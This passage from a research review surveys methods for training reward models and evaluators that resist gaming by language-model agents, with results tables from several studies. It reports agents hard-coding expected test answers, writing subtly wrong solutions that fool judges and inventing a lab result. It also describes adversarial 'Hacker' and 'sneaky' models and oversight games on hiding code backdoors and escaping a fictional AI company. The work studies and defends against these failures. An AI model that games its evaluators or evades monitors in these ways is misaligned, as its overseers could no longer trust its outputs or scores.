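The evaluator still scores A higher, but it responds less strongly to the agent's latest behaviour. The smaller gap would not change the agent's update here, because there are only two kinds of reply and GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. With three or more kinds, stored negatives shrink some gaps more than others and can change the ranking, as they did with the invented facts.

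Stored negatives also introduce a bias. Suppose the agent now produces A 80% of the time and B 20%, matching GPT-5-Chat. An evaluator trained only on current negatives would score A and B equally. If half its negatives came from when the agent split evenly between the two, it would still score A higher by 0.77, pushing the agent past 80%. Ma and colleagues show that the store makes the scores more accurate if it removes more noise than it adds bias. Their store held 4,096 comparisons, enough for about 16 of the 748 training steps. A store this short probably adds little bias, but it no longer holds examples of a trick that the agent dropped a hundred steps ago, so it can't help the evaluator keep recognizing that trick.

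The table gives average scores over four sets of prompts. A score of 50 means the judge rated the agent's replies as highly as the reference replies.

| Agent | Judge | Supervised fine-tuning | GAD | GAD with stored negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 72B | 48.2 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen3.5, 27B | 42.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | Gemma 3, 27B | 43.2 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
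| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen2.5, 72B | 47.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Qwen3.5, 27B | 39.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | Gemma 3, 27B | 41.4 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

Stored negatives improved on GAD by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average. They helped in all 24 combinations of agent, judge and prompt set, though these are not independent tests because they share prompts and agents. The gains are small, but so are GAD's own. For the Qwen agent, two of the three judges' scores showed that stored negatives improved on GAD by more than GAD had improved on supervised fine-tuning.

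It is less clear why the store helps. Ma and colleagues tracked the evaluator's accuracy, meaning how often it preferred GPT-5-Chat's reply to a fresh one by the agent. Accuracy fell below chance at six of the 748 steps without the store and at only one step with it. But those figures come from a single run of each method, and average accuracy was almost the same, at 89.4% without the store and 90.3% with it. Ma and colleagues also did not measure whether the agent returned to old habits less often, which would test the cycling explanation more directly.

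### Searching for the evaluator's mistakes

The agent's past and present outputs contain only the tricks it has already found. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate language model, the adversary, to look for others by writing bad replies that get high scores. Developers never deploy the adversary, so this method resembles AlphaStar's exploiters more than ordinary co-training does.

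They had no program to check whether a reply was bad, so their method, Adv-RM, uses a second evaluator as a rough guide. Let $r_1$ be the score from the evaluator under attack and $r_2$ the score from the second one. If $r_1$ is above the average for ordinary replies to the same prompt, the adversary's reward is

$$r_1(x, y) - \lambda\, r_2(x, y),$$

with $\lambda$ between 8 and 12. Below that average, the adversary gets a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write replies that the first evaluator rates above average and the second rates as terrible.

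The adversary found faults in three of the best reward models of the time. One gave high scores to replies that repeated the prompt, and another to long texts with gibberish in the middle. A third, with 340 billion parameters, overrated replies without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the adversary's reply was worse than the ordinary one in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs, depending on the model. For an older attack that swaps words for synonyms, they agreed in only 13% to 20% of the pairs.

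To repair an evaluator, Bukharin and colleagues kept only replies on which the two evaluators disagreed far more than usual. They paired each with a good ordinary reply marked as the winner, added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, and retrained the evaluator from scratch. After two rounds, their attack no longer worked, and agents could train for two to three times as many steps before getting worse. The process took three times as much computing as ordinary training. The evaluator's accuracy on a standard fixed test rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the improvement hardly showed up there, as in *Cooper*.

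Their own attack stopped working, but other attacks might still succeed. An adversary of this kind also gets no reward for a bad reply that both evaluators score highly, so it misses the blind spots they share. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the trained agents worse, perhaps because the adversary's replies were too similar and the evaluator overfitted to them.

#### Is the highest-scoring text bad?

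Adv-RM is the closest thing to a test of contrastive dreaming, but contrastive dreaming has no second evaluator. It assumes that a text is bad if the search pushed its score very high. In the earlier example with independent errors, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers had an expected quality of 2.29 standard deviations above average, so labelling it bad would have been a mistake. The assumption also gets worse as the evaluator improves, because the text that a perfect evaluator scores highest is the best text.

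The second evaluator appears to be essential to Adv-RM. In a simulated setting with a known measure of quality, 93% of the adversary's attacks produced a poor reply that scored highly. This fell to 16% when Bukharin and colleagues stopped giving extra weight to the second evaluator's score. But disagreement between evaluators is useful only when it is extreme. It had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary replies (−0.05) but a strong negative correlation with the quality of the adversary's replies (−0.70).

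In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang use the evaluator's own scores to write replies that it misjudges. Their search starts from a reply labeled good or bad and looks for a variant that the evaluator scores wrongly, while trying to preserve the original's quality. The variant keeps the original's label, so a high score alone does not make it a negative example.

#### Small changes

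Developers can be surer of the label if they start from a text of known quality and change it only slightly. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained evaluators on texts with typing errors, word swaps chosen using the evaluator's gradients, or an unrelated sentence inserted. They added a penalty if the altered text scored higher than the original. This requires judging only that the change did not improve the text, not whether either version is good. They also trained evaluators to withstand small shifts in the numbers that represent each word, which is closest to what Bricman meant by adversarial robustness.

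They then attacked the evaluators. In the first three attacks in the table, a program had up to 512 steps to edit a rejected reply so that it outscored the preferred one. In the last, the program inserted a random sentence into the preferred reply, and the attack succeeded if the score rose. The figures are success rates against a reward model with 3 billion parameters, so lower is better.

| The evaluator's extra training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible word swaps | Inserted sentence |
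|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Typing errors | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in word representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| All four | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack often gave only modest protection against the others. After training on typing errors, other kinds of scoring model, such as those that rank search results, sometimes became easier to fool with inserted sentences. Combining the attacks in training worked best overall, which is a good reason to value variety in negative examples over number.

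Plausible word swaps still succeeded 97% of the time, although they took more edits (83 on average, up from 49). In some of these cases the higher score may be correct, because a swap that replaces a wrong name in a rejected reply with the right one improves the reply.

The extra training also helped when Tamber and colleagues used the evaluators to train agents. Agents trained against the combined version drifted less from the starting model. A language-model judge also preferred their answers about 46% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% for agents trained against the ordinary evaluator. The rest were ties.

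### Deciding which high-scoring outputs are bad

GAD and RARO count every output of the agent as bad, which mislabels good work once the agent does better than its references. Counting every output of an adversary as bad causes the same problem earlier, because a model that searches for high scores will sometimes earn them by doing good work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of labels matters.

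The method has two stages. In the first, an adversary called the Hacker looks for replies that a frozen evaluator scores too highly, while a small second evaluator, the Auditor, learns to detect them from the frozen evaluator's internal activations instead of the text. The Hacker gets a higher reward if the Auditor classifies its reply as genuine. In the second stage, a new agent trains on the frozen evaluator's score multiplied by a power of the Auditor's probability that the reply is genuine, so a high-scoring reply gets little reward if the Auditor assigns it a low probability.

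The Auditor's positive examples are replies that people preferred and that also passed a check against the task's true measure of quality. Its negative examples are Hacker replies with a high value of

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the Hacker's reply outscores the preferred reply, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies' scores. If the preferred reply scores 2, the rejected one 1 and the Hacker's 4, then $G = 2$. $C$ measures how closely the Hacker's reply and the preferred reply differ from the rejected one in the same direction inside the frozen evaluator, and it is 1 when the directions match. In this example, the Hacker's reply gets $S = 0.2$ if $C = 0.9$ and probably stays out of the negative examples, but if $C = 0.2$ it gets $S = 1.6$ and goes in.

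The table compares this filter with other rules. Detection is the chance that the Auditor rates a random genuine reply above a random exploit, so guessing would score 0.5. The last column gives the share of programming tasks on which the final agent cheated, for instance by hard-coding the answers the tests expected.

| Which Hacker replies count as negative | Detection | Cheating by the final agent |
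|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0.74 | 27.9% |
| Those with high $G$ | 0.78 | 21.7% |
| Those that fail a check of true quality | 0.80 | 19.8% |
| Those with high $S$ | 0.82 | 18.4% |

The final agent cheated about 50% more often when training counted every Hacker reply as bad than when it used the full filter. The filter worked as well as checking true quality, perhaps because it selects harder examples. The agent cheated on 3.8% of the tasks before reinforcement learning and on 56.9% after reinforcement learning without the Auditor, so the method prevents most of the gaming but far from all of it.

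The Hacker's own reward also affects how many of its replies are exploits. When Beigi and colleagues gave the Hacker the same multiplied reward as the final agent, only 44% of its replies were verified exploits, down from 71%. The multiplied reward is high for any good reply that the Auditor accepts, so the Hacker shifted towards producing ordinary good replies.

The filter would be less reliable for an agent that surpasses its examples. A reply that is better than the preferred one in a way not seen in any preferred reply would have a high score and an unusual direction, just like an exploit. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method can miss exploits that look, to the frozen evaluator, like genuine improvements.

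Beigi and colleagues compared the Auditor with a frozen evaluator retrained on the Hacker's replies. Agents trained against the retrained evaluator cheated on 32.3% of the tasks. They attribute the Auditor's better result to its continuous monitoring of the agent, whereas retraining fixes the evaluator only once. But the Auditor is also frozen in the second stage. Its advantage more likely comes from reading the internal activations, or from the agent having to satisfy two models instead of one. A more capable agent, or one trained for longer, might eventually game the Auditor.

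#### The hardest examples may have the wrong labels

The Auditor's training data include up to 1,000 stored replies from earlier versions of the Hacker. A reply enters the store only if it passes the filter and the Auditor still classifies it as genuine, and it is removed once the Auditor learns to recognise it. Increasing the store from 250 to 1,000 replies cut the final agent's cheating from 25.0% to 18.4%, while doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference.

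Keeping only the supposed negatives that an evaluator accepts saves space, but it also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose that 5% of the supposed negatives are really good, and that the evaluator rejects 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. Of every 100 examples, the store then keeps 9.5 bad ones and 4.5 good ones. Almost a third of the stored labels are wrong, and further training on them teaches the evaluator to reject good work. So a store of hard examples needs more careful labelling than a random sample does. Random sampling, which Ma and colleagues used for their store, does not concentrate the errors.

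### Errors with a known label

If developers plant an error themselves, they have more reason to trust the label. Juneja and colleagues train one model to alter a correct step in a worked mathematics solution and another, the evaluator, to judge whether the step is correct. The first model receives a reward of 1 if it makes the step wrong and the evaluator accepts it, 0 if the evaluator catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct, which discourages it from submitting good steps. A program decides whether the step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. This test is crude and could label a valid step as wrong because it takes a different route.

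Juneja and colleagues used the finished evaluator to choose between steps that other models proposed, not to train an agent. With this evaluator, the share of problems those models solved was on average 3.4 percentage points higher than with the best evaluator trained in other ways.

*SPC* (2025) uses a stricter rule. A language model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The pair goes into the training data only if at least 75% of the attempts succeed from the original step and none succeed from the altered one. This removes many doubtful labels, but it also removes errors that the model sometimes corrects, so the evaluator trains on fewer minor mistakes.

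#### Helpful and sneaky roles

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, went further and had the agent write complete wrong solutions. Their work at OpenAI used grade-school mathematics problems with an answer key. One language model, the "prover", earned reward for solutions that the evaluator, or "verifier", scored as convincing, but the solutions had to be correct when it played the helpful role and wrong when it played the sneaky role.

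Each solution's label came from the answer key, not from the role of the model that wrote it. The evaluator trained on solutions from the starting model and from every earlier round, with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each. Knowing which model wrote a solution therefore didn't help the evaluator judge it, whereas in GAD the label is which model wrote the response.

An ideal evaluator in this game accepts all of the helpful role's solutions, which are always correct (completeness), and rejects every wrong solution that any prover could write (soundness). An agent that only tries to be right does little to test soundness, because it makes only accidental errors. Kirchner and colleagues proved that the evaluator has both properties at an equilibrium in which it moves first and the agent responds as well as it can. If the evaluator accepted any wrong solution, the sneaky role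 would submit it. This setup is close to the aim of future exploitation, since the evaluator has to prepare for the agent's best reply. But the proof assumes that the agent can write any solution, and in practice Kirchner and colleagues alternated between training the two models.

Over successive rounds, the sneaky role took longer to find convincing wrong solutions. Its early solutions contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones might contain a single mistake in turning words into an equation. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got better at judging the helpful role's work and worse at judging the sneaky role's, though the test of the sneaky role had design flaws. The method worked when the evaluator had used between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the agent's computing power, but training was unstable when it had used a ten-thousandth. When the evaluator was as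 large as the agent, later rounds did not make it harder to fool, possibly because an agent can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

An evaluator can also learn to detect planted errors without checking the work. When Kirchner and colleagues changed the reward to put more weight on whether each role gave the kind of answer it was supposed to, the evaluator did not steadily improve. They suspect that the two roles quickly developed different styles, and that the evaluator learned to recognise these instead of checking the mathematics.

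#### What followed

Playing both roles reduced the share of problems the helpful agent solved to about 60%, compared with about 80% for an agent trained only to be correct. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) avoids this loss by using two models. One solves the problem, and the other rewrites the solution so that the evaluator can check it, while keeping the answer the same. A sneaky version of the second model argues for a wrong answer. It is given the correct answer so that it doesn't have to solve the problem to be sure its own answer is wrong.

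In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver was correct 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions were correct 56.9% of the time, while their version of the original game reached only 22.3% accuracy. They suggest that part of this difference may be because the original game's agent had no room to reason before writing its solution. The sneaky model needed more training to fool the evaluator in the second round than in the first, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

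The two games also keep old examples in different proportions. Kirchner and colleagues weighted all past rounds equally, as fictitious play would suggest. Kim and Lee gave each round twice the weight of the previous one, so after several rounds about half the examples come from the latest round and a quarter from the one before it. This is close to Ma and colleagues' half-and-half mixture, except that older rounds never disappear completely. None of these studies compared the proportions on the same task.

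*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) applies the idea to search. One model finds useful evidence and another finds misleading evidence for a third model, which writes the answer. In a simplified version of the game, the model that finds misleading evidence largely determines how much evidence the answering model should require.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) tested an evaluator without such training against a deceptive model. In each discussion of up to 12 rounds, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended a wrong answer to a difficult science question, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 decided whether to accept it. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers, and 18 of 198 when Sonnet was told that its opponent was a smaller model, though the difference could be due to chance. Sonnet was only following instructions, and a model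 trained by reinforcement learning to deceive Haiku would probably succeed more often.

#### Planting errors without an answer key

Most of these methods rely on problems with known answers, where a program could have rewarded the agent directly. The table compares ways of labelling negative examples and the mistake each is likely to cause.

| Method | What counts as a negative example | Likely labelling mistake |
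|---|---|---|
| GAD, with or without Ma and colleagues' store | Any output of the agent | Good outputs count as bad |
| Bukharin and colleagues | A reply that one evaluator likes and another strongly dislikes | The second evaluator is wrong |
| Beigi and colleagues | A high-scoring reply that differs from the rejected one in an unusual way | A new kind of improvement counts as bad |
| Tamber and colleagues | An altered text that outscores its original | The change was an improvement |
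| *SPC* | A step from which no attempt succeeds | The step was valid but confusing |
| Kirchner and colleagues | A solution with a wrong final answer | Bad reasoning with a right answer counts as good |

A grant abstract has no answer key, but developers can still plant errors in one. They might take a funded abstract and replace its sample of 4,000 patients with one of 12, or change its method to one that could not answer the research question. They would know the altered version was worse without having to judge how good the original was. To stop the evaluator from just learning to recognise edited text, they could also make harmless edits of the same kind, such as changing 4,000 patients to 4,100, and train the evaluator to score those the same as the original. This method would cover only the faults that the developers thought of or that a model generated for them.

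## How far ahead of the agent the evaluator must be

Harder negative examples are meant to keep the evaluator ahead of the agent, but it isn't obvious what being ahead means. Bricman ranks agents and evaluators on a single scale in the second premise, and claims in the fourth that both can keep learning while the evaluator is slightly ahead. Neither premise includes a way to measure the lead before the agent starts gaming the evaluator, and the measures researchers use instead often give conflicting results.

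### Three meanings of "ahead"

An evaluator might be ahead of the agent in three ways. It might solve the task more often than the agent does. It might be good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure of this is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Finally, the evaluator might stay accurate on answers that training has selected for their high scores. Bricman calls this last ability the evaluator's capability.

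An evaluator's skill at the task, its accuracy in telling right answers from wrong ones, and its resistance to gaming can differ widely. Suppose the agent has to multiply 4,321 by 5,678, and the evaluator checks only the remainder after division by nine, which it finds by adding up digits. The correct product, 24,534,638, passes, and so does about one wrong answer in nine if the wrong answers are spread evenly over the remainders. This evaluator can't multiply the two numbers, yet its AUC is $8/9 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 1/9 = 0.94$. It also has no resistance to gaming, because an agent can earn full reward by writing any number with the right remainder.

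A second evaluator does the multiplication itself, gets it right eight times in nine, and accepts only answers that match its own. It accepts a wrong answer only if the agent happens to make the same mistake. It rejects one right answer in nine, so its AUC is also 0.94. An agent could game it only by learning to reproduce its mistakes, which it makes on a ninth of the problems. The two evaluators have the same AUC because that measure counts all errors alike, but training rewards the agent for finding wrong answers that score well.

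An evaluator does not need to be able to solve the task when a good answer contains the evidence that it is good. In the Countdown game, few people can quickly find a way to make 24 from 3, 3, 8 and 8, but anyone can check that $8 \div (3 - 8 \div 3)$ works. A grant abstract contains only some of the evidence needed to judge it. A reader can see that a sentence is unclear, but cannot tell from the text whether anyone obtained the preliminary result it reports.

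### Which kind of lead limits gaming

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested whether the gap between agent and evaluator or the quality of the evaluator determines how soon and how deeply an agent games it. The agents were Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, which initially solved 33% and 61% of held-out grade-school mathematics problems, respectively. The evaluators were ready-made language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, kept frozen while the agents trained. Each read a problem and the agent's solution, without the correct answer, and replied yes or no to whether the final answer was right, with no chance to reason first. The agent's reward was the evaluator's confidence in "yes", rescaled to between 0 and 1.

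For each pairing, Wang set a threshold at which the evaluator initially accepted 80% of the agent's right answers. If the evaluator accepts a share $f_0$ of the wrong answers at the start and a share $f$ later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}.$$

It is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the evaluator now accepts every wrong answer. The table lists all 12 pairings in order of AUC.

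| Evaluator | Agent | AUC at start | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 | Steps until 0.3 | Agent's accuracy, start to step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 0.37 | 49 | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 45 | 61% → 61% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 17 | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 0.67 | 23 | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 17 | 33% → 21% |
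| Qwen2.5, 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 0.65 | 23 | 61% → 59% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 19 | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 0.99 | 13 | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 0.98 | 14 | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen3, 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.98 | 18 | 61% → 47% |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 34 | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 0.97 | 17 | 61% → 43% |

The evaluators accepted more and more of the agents' answers while accuracy stayed flat or fell. The agents wrote fluent solutions with a mistake in them, rather than strange strings of text that triggered a "yes". In one solution that the 7B evaluator accepted, every step is right until the end, where the agent adds 5, 8 and 28 and gets 31 instead of 41.

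As a control, Wang trained both agents on the true answers with the same settings. The larger agent's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so it could have improved with a better reward. The smaller agent showed no clear gain, so the settings may partly explain its flat accuracy against the best evaluators. The settings alone don't explain its fall to 2% against the smallest OLMo model, because its accuracy in the control ended about where it began.

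Matching the agent's ability at the task did almost nothing to stop an evaluator from accepting wrong answers. Wang tested two evaluators, the 1.5B Qwen2.5 model and the 0.6B Qwen3 model, which solved 60.5% and 58.5% of the problems, close to the larger agent's 61%. By the end, both accepted almost every wrong answer that agent gave.

The AUC was a better guide. Its correlation with the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), so a higher AUC generally went with shallower gaming. But it left a good deal unexplained, since three evaluators with AUCs between 0.83 and 0.84 ended with fooled fractions from 0.67 to 0.85. Wang also cites work by Yuzhen Huang and colleagues, who found that agents could game more accurate model-based checkers too, especially fine-tuned ones. A high AUC may be less reassuring, then, when developers have trained the evaluator for the task.

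Wang planned two comparisons in advance to test whether the gap between evaluator and agent determines how long the evaluator lasts. The gap was the evaluator's AUC minus the agent's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds. In the first comparison, the gap was 2.40 for the small agent with the 3B Qwen evaluator and 1.49 for the large agent with the 7B evaluator. The 3B evaluator reached a fooled fraction of one half after about 26 steps, and the 7B evaluator took 3.5 times as long. If the gap determined how long an evaluator lasts, the 3B evaluator would have lasted at least as long as the 7B. In the second comparison, the evaluator with the larger gap also reached one half sooner, after about 19 steps against 37.

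The more capable agent also did not consistently game a given evaluator sooner, contrary to what the second premise would suggest. It reached 0.5 sooner than the smaller agent against the 7B Qwen evaluator, but reached 0.3 at about the same time. It took longer than the smaller agent against the 3B evaluator.

These results are weak evidence about the situation that worries Bricman. Only one evaluator was smaller than its agent, and it solved the problems about as well as the agent did. Both agents were small, and each pairing had two to four runs. With 12 pairings, Wang couldn't statistically separate the effect of the AUC from that of the gap. The gap in these comparisons also subtracts the agent's skill at solving problems, not its skill at gaming the evaluator. If the smaller agent was wrong more often, it also had more chances to find wrong answers that the evaluator rated highly. Wang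 cites an experiment by Zachary Kenton and colleagues in which the evaluator was weaker than the agent, and weakening it further made gaming faster.

Wang's evidence on the ranking claim is mixed. Within each of the three families with more than one size of evaluator, the larger evaluator was fooled less deeply, as a single ranking would predict. The ranking did not hold across families. The Llama 3B evaluator had a lower AUC than the 3B and 7B Qwen evaluators, so answers that fooled those two should also have fooled it. When Wang gave it such answers, they only partly fooled it.

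### The gap as a difference in ratings

The proposal that a gap determines the outcome owes much to Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treat oversight as a game between an evaluator and an agent that tries to get past it, and they borrow the Elo rating system from chess. Every model gets one rating for overseeing, $E_{\text{eval}}$, and a separate one for evading oversight, $E_{\text{agent}}$. The evaluator's chance of winning is

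$$P(\text{evaluator wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_{\text{agent}} - E_{\text{eval}})/400}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, on which an evaluator 400 points behind wins one game in eleven.

Engels and colleagues then relate these ratings to general ability, measured by the scores language models earn when members of the public vote between their answers. Below some level of general ability, a model can't play the game, and the rating stays flat. Above that level, the rating rises linearly with general ability until the model plays as well as anyone can, then levels off. The slope can differ between games and between the two roles.

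An evaluator can fall behind an agent even when both gain the same amount of general ability. Suppose 100 points of general ability add 50 points to a model's rating as an evaluator and 150 points to its rating as an agent. If an evaluator and an agent start out evenly matched and both gain 200 points of general ability, the evaluator ends up 200 rating points behind, and its chance of winning the oversight game drops from 50% to 24%. Developers who kept the evaluator a fixed distance ahead in general ability would therefore still lose control of the agent.

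The slopes differed across the four games. The last column of the table gives the chance that every step succeeds in a chain of oversight, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. The figures are for a final agent 400 points above the first evaluator in general ability, using the best number of steps.

| Game | The agent's aim | Evaluator's rating as ability rises | Agent's rating as ability rises | Success of the chain |
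|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Stay hidden among five villagers | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | Persuade a judge | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less impressive than it looks, since a judge who picks a side at random succeeds half the time. In Backdoor Code, ability helps the agent much more than the evaluator, which makes it look like the most worrying game. But the stronger agents did better mainly because more of their faulty programs ran as intended. Their working backdoors were no more likely to escape notice than those of weaker agents.

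Wang's results fit this model better than they first appear to. Engels and colleagues predict the winner from the difference between two ratings specific to the game, and don't claim that a gap in general ability or size is enough. This difference is close to Bricman's definition of the evaluator's lead. But one has to play the game to learn the ratings. Engels and colleagues also prompted their models to evade oversight rather than training them to do it, so the ratings reflect an agent's first attempt, whereas an agent in reinforcement learning gets thousands of attempts against the same evaluator.

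Elo ratings also assume, as the second premise does, that ability can be measured on a single scale. But one evaluator might catch every arithmetic error and miss every wrong choice of method, while another does the reverse. If one agent tries to fool them with bad arithmetic and a second agent with bad methods, each evaluator wins every game against one agent and loses every game against the other. The best-fitting ratings put all four models level and predict even odds in every pairing, when in fact the same side always wins. Overseeing both agents requires an evaluator that catches both kinds of error, and raising either evaluator's rating may not produce one.

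### Making the evaluator larger while both models learn

The evaluators used by Wang and by Engels and colleagues did not learn from the agent. Bou and colleagues varied the size of an evaluator that did learn from the agent. Their method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning, trains an agent on reference answers alone. They tested it on three tasks with checkable answers and used the checker only to measure progress, not for training. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers, solving Countdown problems by editing a small Python file (Countdown-Code), and working out a molecule's chemical formula from a line of text describing its structure. For each task, they kept the agent the same size and tried larger evaluators.

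| Task | Agent | Supervised fine-tuning | Verifiable reward | Evaluator the same size as the agent | Larger evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.6B | 0.5% | 93.8% | 86.1% | 94.9% (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 1.7B | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) |
| Chemical formulas | 8B | 94.5% | 67.9% | 77.3% | 81.6% (32B) |

Scores on Countdown-Code are average rewards, with 1 for a program that passes the test and 0.2 for a readable program that fails. The smaller evaluators stopped helping the agent after a while or made it worse. Training with the 14B evaluator produced scores close to those from the verifiable reward, and training with the 32B evaluator, about 19 times the agent's size, produced higher ones after 4,000 steps. But the final difference is within the margin of error, and Bou and colleagues trained for longer with the learned evaluators, so it is safer to conclude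 that the large evaluator matched the verifiable reward than that it beat it. On the chemistry task, the learned evaluator has a clear advantage over the verifiable reward, though fine-tuning on the reference answers beat both.

A learned evaluator can outdo an exact one, and Bou and colleagues suggest this is because it gives partial credit. If an agent solves a kind of problem 10% of the time, all eight of its attempts at one problem fail with probability $0.9^8$, or 43%. An exact checker then gives all eight the same score, so GRPO gets no training signal. The learned evaluators tended to give higher scores to wrong answers that were closer to correct, and larger evaluators did this more reliably.

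Besides the reference answers, the evaluators had instructions that stated the rules for a valid solution on Countdown-Code and described the reference as the exact product on multiplication. A large language model that knows the rules can check a Countdown expression from the start, so part of the benefit of size may come from following instructions better. All the Countdown-Code references had also passed a programmatic check, which makes correctness a reliable clue to where an answer came from. In GAD, which had no such clue, a larger evaluator did not help the smallest agent.

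In another of their experiments, a generally capable but frozen evaluator worked less well than a 14B evaluator that kept learning. The agent had to write abstracts of research papers with no indication that the real abstracts used as references were all biomedical. The frozen evaluator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, did have this information and compared each of the agent's abstracts with a real one. The reward rose steadily, but by the end of training 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters, which is ecology. The agent trained against the 14B evaluator wrote almost entirely biomedical abstracts on varied subjects. Haiku judged one pair at a time, so it could not detect the repetition, but it had enough information to reject the oyster abstracts for being in the wrong field and still chose them.

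#### The grant abstracts

The largest experiment paired a 32B agent, which wrote grant abstracts from their titles, with a 235B evaluator. Judges saw a real abstract and a generated one side by side and tried to pick out the generated one. The table shows how often they picked the real one by mistake, so 50% would mean they could not tell the two apart.

| Author of the abstract | Biomedical researchers fooled | Five language models fooled, on average |
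|---|---|---|
| The agent before training | 44% | at most 4% |
| The agent after training | 55% | 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21% | 0% |

The researchers, who all had or were studying for a biomedical doctorate, could no longer tell the trained agent's abstracts from real ones. The language models still could about two times in three. This somewhat supports the third premise, that human judges will fall behind, at least for the narrow task of spotting an imitation. It also means that an agent can fool one judge while another can usually still tell its work from the real thing.

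Training was unstable. The evaluator's accuracy on the agent's latest abstracts repeatedly fell when the agent found a feature that fooled the evaluator, then recovered as the evaluator learned to discount that feature. The rate at which the abstracts fooled outside judges also rose and fell, so the result depends partly on which version of the agent the developers keep. The evaluator's accuracy on stored abstracts from earlier in training stayed high throughout, which suggests that it was not forgetting the features it had learned to discount.

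An evaluator seven times the agent's size still could not check facts missing from its input. Bou and colleagues print an abstract about acute kidney injury in which the agent made up a successful result in mice. They propose giving both models real research results, which would let the evaluator check each abstract against those results.

### What a small evaluator cannot detect

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, proved that an evaluator with $p$ adjustable parameters can't reliably tell the full range of positive examples from a fixed set of about $p/\varepsilon^2$ of them. Here $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference in average score that any such evaluator can find between the two, and the estimate omits constants and a logarithmic factor. An agent that memorised this set and recited from it at random would pass,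 no matter how many other good answers it never gave.

The reasoning goes in three steps. Take one evaluator, with scores between 0 and 1, and draw $m$ positive examples at random. The chance that its average score on them differs from its average on all positive examples by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. Next, count the evaluators. There are infinitely many, but two with nearly the same parameters give nearly the same scores, so it is enough to check about $(K/\varepsilon)^p$ of them, where $K$ depends on how sensitive the scores are to the parameters. The chance that *any* of them notices a difference is then at most

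$$2\left(\frac{K}{\varepsilon}\right)^{p} e^{-2m\varepsilon^2},$$

which becomes tiny once $m$ is somewhat larger than $p \log(K/\varepsilon)/(2\varepsilon^2)$. Giving the evaluator more training examples does not help, because the number of parameters is what limits it.

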